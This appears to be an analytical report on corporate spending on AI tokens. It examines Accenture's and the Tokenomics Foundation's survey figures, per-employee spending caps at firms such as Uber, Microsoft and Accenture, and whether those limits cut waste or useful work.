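The Tokenomics Foundation's survey is not fully independent of the companies that sell AI or advice about its cost. According to IDC, the Linux Foundation launched the Tokenomics Foundation this year with support from Accenture, Microsoft, Google Cloud and others. In the survey, the share of confident companies drops from 34 per cent among the smallest to 14 per cent in the next group, then climbs to 23 per cent among those with revenue above $10 billion. The Tokenomics Foundation therefore overstates the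 finding when it writes that confidence falls as revenue rises. Small firms may be more confident because they have only a few bills to read, and the largest can afford specialists.

Many companies lose track of their AI spending at the start of the chain because they buy AI in several ways. In the same survey, 96 per cent bought it from model developers, 87 per cent through cloud companies and 64 per cent inside other software. A request an employee makes inside a sales program may never pass through the firm's own gateway, and the software seller may not itemise it on the bill.

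Different people hold the records for the later steps. Accenture describes finance chiefs who see the cost, technology chiefs who see the usage and business managers who see the results. In the Foundation's survey, 88 per cent of companies had assigned responsibility for AI costs, but 26 per cent of all respondents said several functions shared it. IDC recommends naming one accountable owner for each AI workload before spending anything on it. For the contract summaries, the owner would need access to the legal department's timesheets as well as the token bill.

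Accenture also lists the reasons companies give for failing to link spending to value. Fifty-seven per cent cite poor coordination between business and technology staff, 51 per cent say they lack the data or analytical skills, and 50 per cent struggle to separate AI's contribution from other factors. Better records would help with the first two problems, but half the companies would still have the third, which is the counterfactual problem.

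The Foundation found that companies using a model router were four times as likely to be able to show value to their finance chief. Other differences between the companies may explain this. A router needs a gateway that every request passes through, so the companies using one probably had better logs too. Companies that are good at managing costs may also be more likely to buy a router.

### What Accenture published in July

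Accenture Tokenomics, a service the firm launched five weeks after the leak, has three stages. Accenture first identifies which workflows and agents use tokens, then changes models and adds controls, and then keeps monitoring the results. Seven software tools support this work, including one that scores a client's waste using 135 inputs and another that enforces budgets while agents run.

A third tool, Command Center, shows the "cost per successful business action". Accenture's measure is sensible if it includes the cost of checking and someone other than the supplier decides what counts as successful. The launch announcement does not settle either point.

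The announcement's figures do not by themselves support its argument for acting now. It cites a Goldman Sachs projection that token use could grow 24-fold by 2030 while the cost per token falls by 60 to 70 per cent a year, and warns that total spending can still rise as a result. Over four years, even a 60 per cent annual fall would reduce the cost of a token to 2.6 per cent of its present level, so 24 times as many tokens would cost 39 per cent less in total than today. Spending could still rise if suppliers kept part of the saving as profit or customers moved to more expensive models.

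Guan told Estrada that the use of one AI tool at Accenture had risen 113-fold in ten weeks, equivalent to growth of 60 per cent a week. A new tool that went from ten users to 1,130 in that time would grow just as fast, so the increase need not be alarming. The 19 per cent of users behind about 80 per cent of the tool's cost each spent, on average, about 17 times as much as the others. Accenture could use this to decide whose work to examine first, but it could not tell from spending alone whose use was wasteful.

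Its strongest claim is that an internal platform, which routes work among models, handles about 8.7 trillion tokens a week at roughly one sixth of what the most capable models would cost. That is plausible. If a tenth of the tokens went to top models, the rest would have to cost about 7 per cent as much on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs only 1 per cent as much as GPT-6 Astra. But the comparison assumes that Accenture would otherwise have used top models for everything. The platform also runs on Accenture's own infrastructure, so the saving depends on how the firm counts its hardware costs. Accenture gives no success rates either, and in the contract example differences in those rates could cancel the saving entirely.

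In a separate environment, Accenture set a mid-priced model as the default, but a large share of employees still switched to the most powerful one. Accenture presents this as a source of rising costs. Some employees may have been wasteful, while others may have switched because the default had already failed. The firm could investigate this by randomly varying the default and comparing how much AI-produced work employees accepted.

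Accenture reports that a telecom operator cut its annual AI spending by 68 per cent, but it does not report whether the quality or quantity of the operator's work changed. Without that information, it is unclear whether the cut improved the operator's return on its AI spending.

A finance example comes closer to a full calculation. A quarterly slide deck that once took three analysts 15 hours now takes one person two hours and "a couple hundred dollars" of tokens, and Accenture values the freed time at thousands of dollars. If the 15 hours were the three analysts' combined total, the saving is 13 hours, or $975 at $75 an hour. If each analyst spent 15 hours, the saving is 43 hours, or about $3,200, which fits Accenture's description better. Either way the saving exceeds the token bill, though Accenture says the return depends on what people do with the freed time.

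The report also claims that if token prices fell by 25 per cent, only 15 per cent of organisations would keep the savings, while the others would spend them on more or better AI. Accenture obtained this figure by simulating responses with 6,000 synthetic executive profiles, not by asking real executives.

### The September study and its $5.6 million

In September Accenture published *The CIO's Guide to AI Tokenomics*, which draws on a survey of 750 top executives in 17 countries the previous July. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Ausgaben für KI-Tokens oft nicht klar geschäftsfördernd*, companies could link less than 20 per cent of their token spending to a measurable business result. Accenture's German-language press release, *Tokenomics* (2026), likewise reported that about 80 per cent could not be clearly attributed.

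Spending that a firm cannot link to business results may still be useful. The unattributed 80 per cent could include some of the most useful work in a company, such as an engineer's daily use of an assistant, along with the most pointless. The figure is also hard to interpret, because Accenture's summary describes a combination of survey answers, analysis and consulting work and doesn't mention an audit of invoices. The survey answers may be unreliable, since executives who cannot trace most of their spending are poorly placed to estimate the untraceable share.

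Questions about what companies do are more informative. Only 7 per cent billed token use to the business units responsible, while 35 per cent could calculate the cost per business result for their largest AI use. At least 28 per cent could therefore calculate that cost without billing the units, although billing may give managers more reason to care about it.

Accenture also found that 30 per cent of companies routed tasks to models automatically, and that 54 per cent of requests went to a stronger model than necessary. Showing that a weaker model would have been enough requires running the same tasks on it and checking the answers. Neither Swiss IT Magazine nor Accenture's summary describes such a test.

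The study's estimate of the benefits appears in a Chinese translation of the summary, *CIO指南：人工智能代币经济学* (门农, 关 and colleagues, 2026), which lists Guan among the authors. For a company that spends $10 million a year on tokens, the estimate has two parts:

| | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided growth in token costs, over 24 months | $4.4 million | Money the company would otherwise have spent |
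| Spending newly linked to a financial result | $1.15 million | Money the company spends anyway |
| Accenture's combined figure | $5.6 million | |

The translation garbles some of the units, but its figures for a company that spends $100 million follow the same pattern.

The second amount comes from better record-keeping. Accenture estimates that companies can currently show a quantified financial result for 20 cents of each dollar they spend on tokens, and that chargeback and closer measurement would raise this to 32 cents. An extra 12 cents per dollar on $10 million of spending comes to about $1.2 million, close to Accenture's figure. But the company has still spent that $1.2 million, so adding it to avoided costs overstates the savings.

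Spending can be linked to a bad result. The manufacturer could document all its spending on contract summaries at a 30 per cent success rate and find that it had lost $400. That discovery would be useful if it led the firm to stop using the agent, but the money saved would then count as an avoided cost. Counting the newly documented spending as well would count the same benefit twice.

The remaining $4.4 million is a saving against a forecast. The executives in the survey expected their token use to grow by 78 per cent over two years. At constant prices, a $10 million bill would rise to $17.8 million, and avoiding $4.4 million of the increase would leave it at $13.4 million, about a third higher than before. If use grew more slowly, there would be less spending to avoid. Accenture stresses that the benefits require no new models or extra investment in AI, but a company would also have to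 subtract the cost of the new controls, including any consultants' fees.

### Other ways to count results

Conaway likes that Salesforce's Agentic Work Units, which count completed tasks, are entirely separate from the computing used to do the work. This removes the reason to run an agent all night just to raise a token count. It also means a task counts the same whether it used 40 cents or $40 of tokens, so a customer would still have to track the cost.

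People can also inflate a count of completed tasks. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address by finding the record, editing it and sending a confirmation. If the supplier counts these steps as three units instead of one, the cost per unit falls by two thirds, although the customer gets the same result. Paying managers for every unit their agents complete can also inflate the count, because they will favour jobs that are easy to divide.

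Most other units have a similar weakness. The remedy that Conaway suggests for code, recording rework alongside accepted changes, can be extended to them:

| Unit | How to raise it without doing more good | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Work Units | Split a job into smaller tasks | Jobs finished from start to end |
| Accepted code changes | Submit smaller changes | Code that needs rework |
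| Resolved customer requests | Close requests early | Customers who come back |
| Accepted summaries | Approve them without reading | Errors found later |

If the manufacturer's paralegal approved all 100 summaries without reading them, the cost per accepted summary would fall from $27 to $4. The firm would save $3,000 on checking and rewriting, but 30 faulty summaries would reach the purchasing department. The firm would be right to stop checking if each of those caused less than $100 of trouble, but not if one of them left out a clause that committed the firm to a million-dollar order. The cost per accepted summary would be $4 in either case.

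To help expose this, the firm could have someone who gains nothing from a high count read a random sample of accepted summaries. Checking twenty a month, at eighteen minutes each, would cost $300, three quarters of the token bill. These checks could catch most kinds of routine carelessness, but a sample of twenty would usually miss a single disastrous summary among a hundred.

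## Spending limits and whether heavy use ended

While most companies were still struggling to link tokens to results, many began limiting how many tokens their staff could use. Tom's Hardware suggested in June that the era of tokenmaxxing might be over, and 404 Media wrote in its report on the Accenture recording that "the wave of uninhibited AI growth is over". Many large companies did withdraw unlimited access during 2026. But Uber, the best-known of them, used far more AI in August than in February, and at least one large supplier's revenue kept climbing.

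### Uber's budget

In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools. Most reports say the money lasted four months, but Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, says it ran out in the first quarter. The earlier date fits better with an April interview.

The overrun is weak evidence of waste. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. A budget based on the old tools would have been too small even if engineers had used every token well. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, raised a more serious concern. He said the trade "becomes harder to justify" without a direct link between the spending and useful features (Fortune, 2026).

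Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Some later accounts left out "for each tool", but someone who used both Cursor and Claude Code could spend $3,000. PYMNTS's *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget* adds that employees could ask to go over the limit. Even $1,500 is generous, because at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with caching, it would pay for about 320 of the forty-step tasks described earlier, or 16 every working day. It comes to $18,000 a year, which a 9 per cent rise in productivity would cover for an engineer who costs $200,000.

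By August Uber had loosened its spending limits. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes a single spending tier that covers all of an engineer's interactive tools. Engineers get alerts at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of their expected spending and need a manager's approval to move up a tier. Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, writes that the company wanted "to avoid imposing strict caps".

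Between February and August, the number of people at Uber using agents each week rose sevenfold and their requests rose 9.4-fold, so the average user made about a third more requests. Total spending had been roughly stable since April, but the cost per unit of use fell. Mills's headline described this as Uber cutting its AI costs, and Orosz put them "down 50%". With the model held constant, a session cost 52 per cent less than at its peak in June, and a thousand requests cost 34 per cent less than at their peak in April. Measuring from a peak gives the largest possible fall, and Uber's session figures began only at the end of May.

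Stable spending can still be high. If Uber used up a year's budget in four months or less and kept spending at that rate, it would spend at least three times the budget over the year. The comparison is rough, because the budget covered coding tools and Medisetty's total covers all of Uber's AI spending.

In August Naga wrote that "we're coming to the end of the so-called tokenmaxxing era" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). He meant that companies would compete to use tokens efficiently rather than to use the most. This was a real change of policy for Uber, which had once ranked its staff by how much they used AI, but it did not reduce the company's AI use.

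### Limits at other companies

Walmart had given staff unlimited use of Code Puppy, an agent it built for tasks such as spreadsheets and presentations. According to *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Miami Herald, Walmart now gives each employee a set number of tokens. This limit affects the kind of office work that Kwak blamed for much of Accenture's consumption, whereas Uber's applied only to coding tools. Retail Systems' *Walmart caps AI tool access after employee demand exceeds budget* does not give the size of the allowance, so it is unknown how many employees will notice it.

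Microsoft's first move was partly a change of supplier. In May it began cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code and moving engineers to a version of its own GitHub Copilot. Fortune (2026) reported that this did not affect Microsoft's wider partnership with Anthropic, including an investment of up to $5 billion. Later an executive vice-president, Jay Parikh, told staff that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". The company switched its default internal model to a cheaper one from OpenAI and gave every division a token budget from July.

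The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* calls Microsoft's division budgets spending caps. ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* calls them targets and quotes an internal guide that sets no figure for individuals. According to the guide, many engineers spend between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a month. A division can stay within its budget even if one engineer spends $5,000, as long as others spend little.

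Sources and leaks from companies including Atlassian, Adobe, Amazon and Citi suggest that limits on employees' AI use were widespread. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reports that Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude and that some companies had cut off certain models. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Bratton and Holmes report in *AT&T Throttles Some Employees’ AI Usage as ‘Tokenminimizing’ Arrives* that AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and that Meta limited spending on Anthropic's models a few months after its staff had competed to use them.

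In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Bain consultant Jue Wang explained why finance departments acted when they did. Her clients' token costs, she said, had been doubling "almost every other month". She gave the example of a company spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total. If that cost kept doubling every two months, it would reach $256 million a month after a year, a rate of growth no company could sustain for long, whatever it thought of the tools.

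A few famous cases can give a misleading picture of ordinary firms. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, talked with more than 50 business customers in June. They concluded that the press had overstated the responses at Meta and Uber, and that the poor incentives behind those responses did not exist at the other organisations they spoke to. They also found that budgets had become normal and ranged from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. They met some of these customers at an AI conference, where enthusiasts are probably over-represented, but budgets of tens of thousands of dollars do not suggest that heavy use has ended.

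### Accenture's $29 allowance

Accenture introduced its own limit on 1 October. The firm told Claude Enterprise users in an internal announcement that it would centrally fund $29 of Claude use per person per month. Anyone who needed more had to find a project or team willing to pay, and supply its budget code. Cox reported that some employees had been spending as much as $1,000 a month.

At Fable 5.2's prices, $29 buys about 36 agent sessions of the size Indiana assumes, or six of the forty-step tasks. That is enough for someone who mostly asks short questions, but a programmer working with agents could spend it on the first morning of the month. Employees on a separate Premium plan get $250 of use a week, or nearly $1,100 a month, which is more than the highest spending Cox mentions.

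Some employees on the ordinary plan therefore tried to upgrade. One, whose monthly use cost more than $500, complained that the support page seemed to block the request and that this had "a significant impact on project costs". Another, who used Claude Code to build a tool for several Accenture clients, usually at a cost of $500 to $1,000 a month, called the change "disappointing". A third said Accenture had taken away their access altogether.

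In its first reply to Cox, Accenture did not dispute the figure. It said it made AI available to everyone and wanted to provide "the right tool for the right work". It then told Forbes that reports of "a firm limit on our people's access" were incorrect, and that the $29 illustrated one part of how it funded the tools. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, quotes this second reply and mostly accepts it.

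Accenture is right that the $29 is an allowance, not a cap. Under a $29 cap, a consultant who uses $700 of Claude a month would have to stop after the first day or two, however useful the rest of her work with it was. Under Accenture's rule, she can continue if her project pays the other $671. This kind of allowance with chargeback leaves the amount of use to someone who knows the work and has to pay for it, instead of setting it in advance. Cox's headline said that employees could "spend only $29", which describes a cap, although his article explains that projects could pay for more.

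That person has a reason to be careful. Waterschoot cites an estimate that more than 65 per cent of Accenture's bookings are at a fixed price. On such a project the client pays the same however much Accenture spends on tokens, so wasted tokens reduce Accenture's profit. No report shows that Accenture changed the rule for this reason.

But chargeback can block useful spending that benefits several projects. Suppose the tool for several clients costs $800 a month in tokens and saves four projects $400 each. Accenture gains $800 a month overall, but no single project would pay $800 to save $400. The four could share the bill if someone organised it, or Accenture could fund shared tools centrally. The Premium plan creates a different problem, because it lets an employee move costs from the project to the central budget without using fewer tokens.

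The $29 is not a firm limit on spending, but Accenture can limit access in other ways. Its announcement warned that a budget code and a licence did not guarantee continued access, and that the firm would review licences periodically. An employee could therefore lose Claude even if their project would cover the cost.

Some kind of limit is unsurprising for a workforce this large. Stan gives Accenture's headcount as about 799,000. If every employee had a licence and used the full $29, the central bill would be $23 million a month, compared with nearly $800 million if they all spent what the heaviest users had been spending.

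### Suppliers' sales

If businesses had given up heavy use, it should show in what they pay their suppliers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. That is a twelvefold increase, and the quarter began after Uber, Walmart and Microsoft had started to restrict use.

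Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Revenue rose about 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144 per cent from the first to the second. Those rates imply sales of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

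Spending limits may have contributed to the slowdown, but other changes would look the same in Anthropic's accounts. When Microsoft moves engineers from Claude Code to Copilot, or Uber tries models that anyone can download, Anthropic can lose revenue even if the customer uses as many tokens as before. Price cuts also reduce revenue per token. Anthropic's sales include consumer subscriptions and tokens that software companies buy to run their own products, and an employer's cap would not affect either. The quarter also ended the day before Accenture's new rule took effect.

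Many articles repeated a story about accidental spending that can be roughly checked against the revenue figures. ITPro wrote that an unnamed company had reportedly spent $500 million on Claude by accident after failing to set limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘You just hired a million bad employees’*, wrote that Amazon had disclosed a loss of that size in a single month, but gave no source. Anthropic's average monthly revenue was about $1.6 billion in the first quarter and $3.9 billion in the second, so $500 million would have been nearly a third of a month's revenue in the first quarter or an eighth in the second. That is possible, but the story remains unconfirmed and should not be treated as evidence.

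Heavy use is normal inside OpenAI. The company put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over twenty working days, that comes to $48,000, or 32 times Uber's monthly limit for a single tool. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and few firms do work that suits agents so well. But half of its researchers use at least that much, so a few people trying to record high use cannot explain the figure.

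### Why limits and rising bills can go together

A limit on each person does not limit the number of people. This invented firm of 1,000 employees caps individual spending at $1,500 a month and, at the same time, gives many more of them access to agents:

| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heaviest users | $5,000 each, $50,000 in all | $1,500 each, $15,000 in all |
| Other users | 90 at $300 each, $27,000 in all | 690 at $300 each, $207,000 in all |
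| Monthly total | $77,000 | $222,000 |

The firm's bill has almost tripled even though its heaviest users have cut their spending by 70 per cent. A reporter who interviewed only those users would hear that heavy use had ended. Much the same happens across the economy when one company limits its spending while others buy their first AI agents.

Falling prices make it even harder to judge use from spending. After the price cuts between Opus 4.1 and Opus 5.5, a fixed monthly limit on Opus would buy 3.75 times as many tokens. As prices fall, a dollar cap allows more use unless the firm lowers it or staff move to more expensive models.

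Rogelberg cites two sets of figures that fit this pattern. Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed grew by 450 per cent, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Together, these changes imply that spending rose 2.75-fold. Those figures end before most of the limits began. The more recent Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index showed by August 2026 that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

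Many large companies stopped encouraging staff to use tokens without regard to cost. Amazon and Meta closed leaderboards, while Uber and Microsoft told staff that using more tokens was not the goal. However, the figures from Anthropic and Uber suggest that heavy use itself was not ending.

### Whether caps cut waste or useful work

George Sivulka, who runs the AI company Hebbia, wrote in an essay quoted by Lichtenberg that "80% of tokens today do nothing." He offered the figure as a parallel to his belief that 80 per cent of employees do nothing, not as a measurement. His company sells software that is supposed to use AI better.

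Uber's engineering records are much better evidence. Before the company changed its settings, an agent with more than 100 tools installed carried 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions in its context, even if it used none of them. Medisetty also compared two ways of running the same database query on a wide table. The query took about 1.43 million tokens when the model handled each step and read the raw result, and 900 tokens when a short script ran it and returned a summary. At Fable 5.2's ordinary input price, the first method would cost more than $11 and the second less than a cent.

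One example of the dashboard that Uber gives its engineers shows $4,162 of spending and about $1,214 of potential savings, or 29 per cent. The example may not be typical, but it suggests that one person can waste a good deal of money while doing worthwhile work.

A cap would not necessarily remove that waste. An engineer who reaches the limit has a reason to look for savings, but may not know that unused tools are filling the agent's context. Uber fixed the problem for everyone by changing how agents load their tools. It also set medium reasoning effort as the default and gave subordinate agents a cheaper model. An engineer who reached a cap on the twentieth of the month would also have saved money, but only by going without an agent for ten days.

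Caps can also push use to other tools. Huang and colleagues found employees stretching their token allowances by using Microsoft 365 Copilot more, which their firms paid for by subscription. This saves the employer money as long as the subscription stays at a flat fee, but it doesn't mean anyone has stopped doing pointless work.

Some people fear that caps hit the best users, and the Accenture employee building a tool for several clients may be an example. Waterschoot argues that a blanket rule treats a person who never opened the tool and a person who built a job around it as the same expense. About a fifth of the users of one AI tool at Accenture ran up most of its cost, so a uniform limit would fall mostly on them. That group could include both the firm's most productive people and its most careless.

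Some firms with large bills have decided that heavy use is worth keeping. Lichtenberg describes an unnamed AI company whose monthly spending on Anthropic rose from $20,000 in December to nearly $1 million in July. "We're not throttling back," it told analysts at the bank UBS, though it had begun sending alerts for high spending and planned to keep administrative staff off the strongest models. Uber executives told investors that coding output per engineer had doubled, and the finance chief said AI had let the company slow its hiring of engineers, according to The Stack. These cases suggest that some heavy use pays, but an AI company is likely to believe in AI, and more code may not mean more of the features that Macdonald was looking for.

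Even reliable figures for each person's total output would not settle where to set a cap, because a cap removes only the spending above it. In this invented example, two engineers each spend $2,000 a month and the firm introduces a limit of $1,500:

| | Value of all the AI's work | Value of the work done with the last $500 | Effect of the cap on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | $10,000 | $300 | Gains $200 |
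| Engineer B | $3,000 | $900 | Loses $400 |

Engineer A gets far more from AI overall, yet the cap improves the firm's return on A's spending and lowers its return on B's. Perhaps A does the most valuable jobs first and then experiments with prototypes, while B leaves a large repair until the end of the month. If B had known about the limit in advance, B could have dropped something less important instead. This is a good argument for Uber's early alerts and for letting a manager approve more spending.

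The evidence that firms can remove waste is stronger than the evidence that individual caps remove it. A firm could test its own cap by raising the limit for a randomly chosen half of the employees who reach it, then comparing how much usable work the two halves finish. Uber already records the cost of each merged change from agents that run unattended, and how often engineers have to undo those changes. To test a spending limit, it would need the same records for engineers' own sessions.
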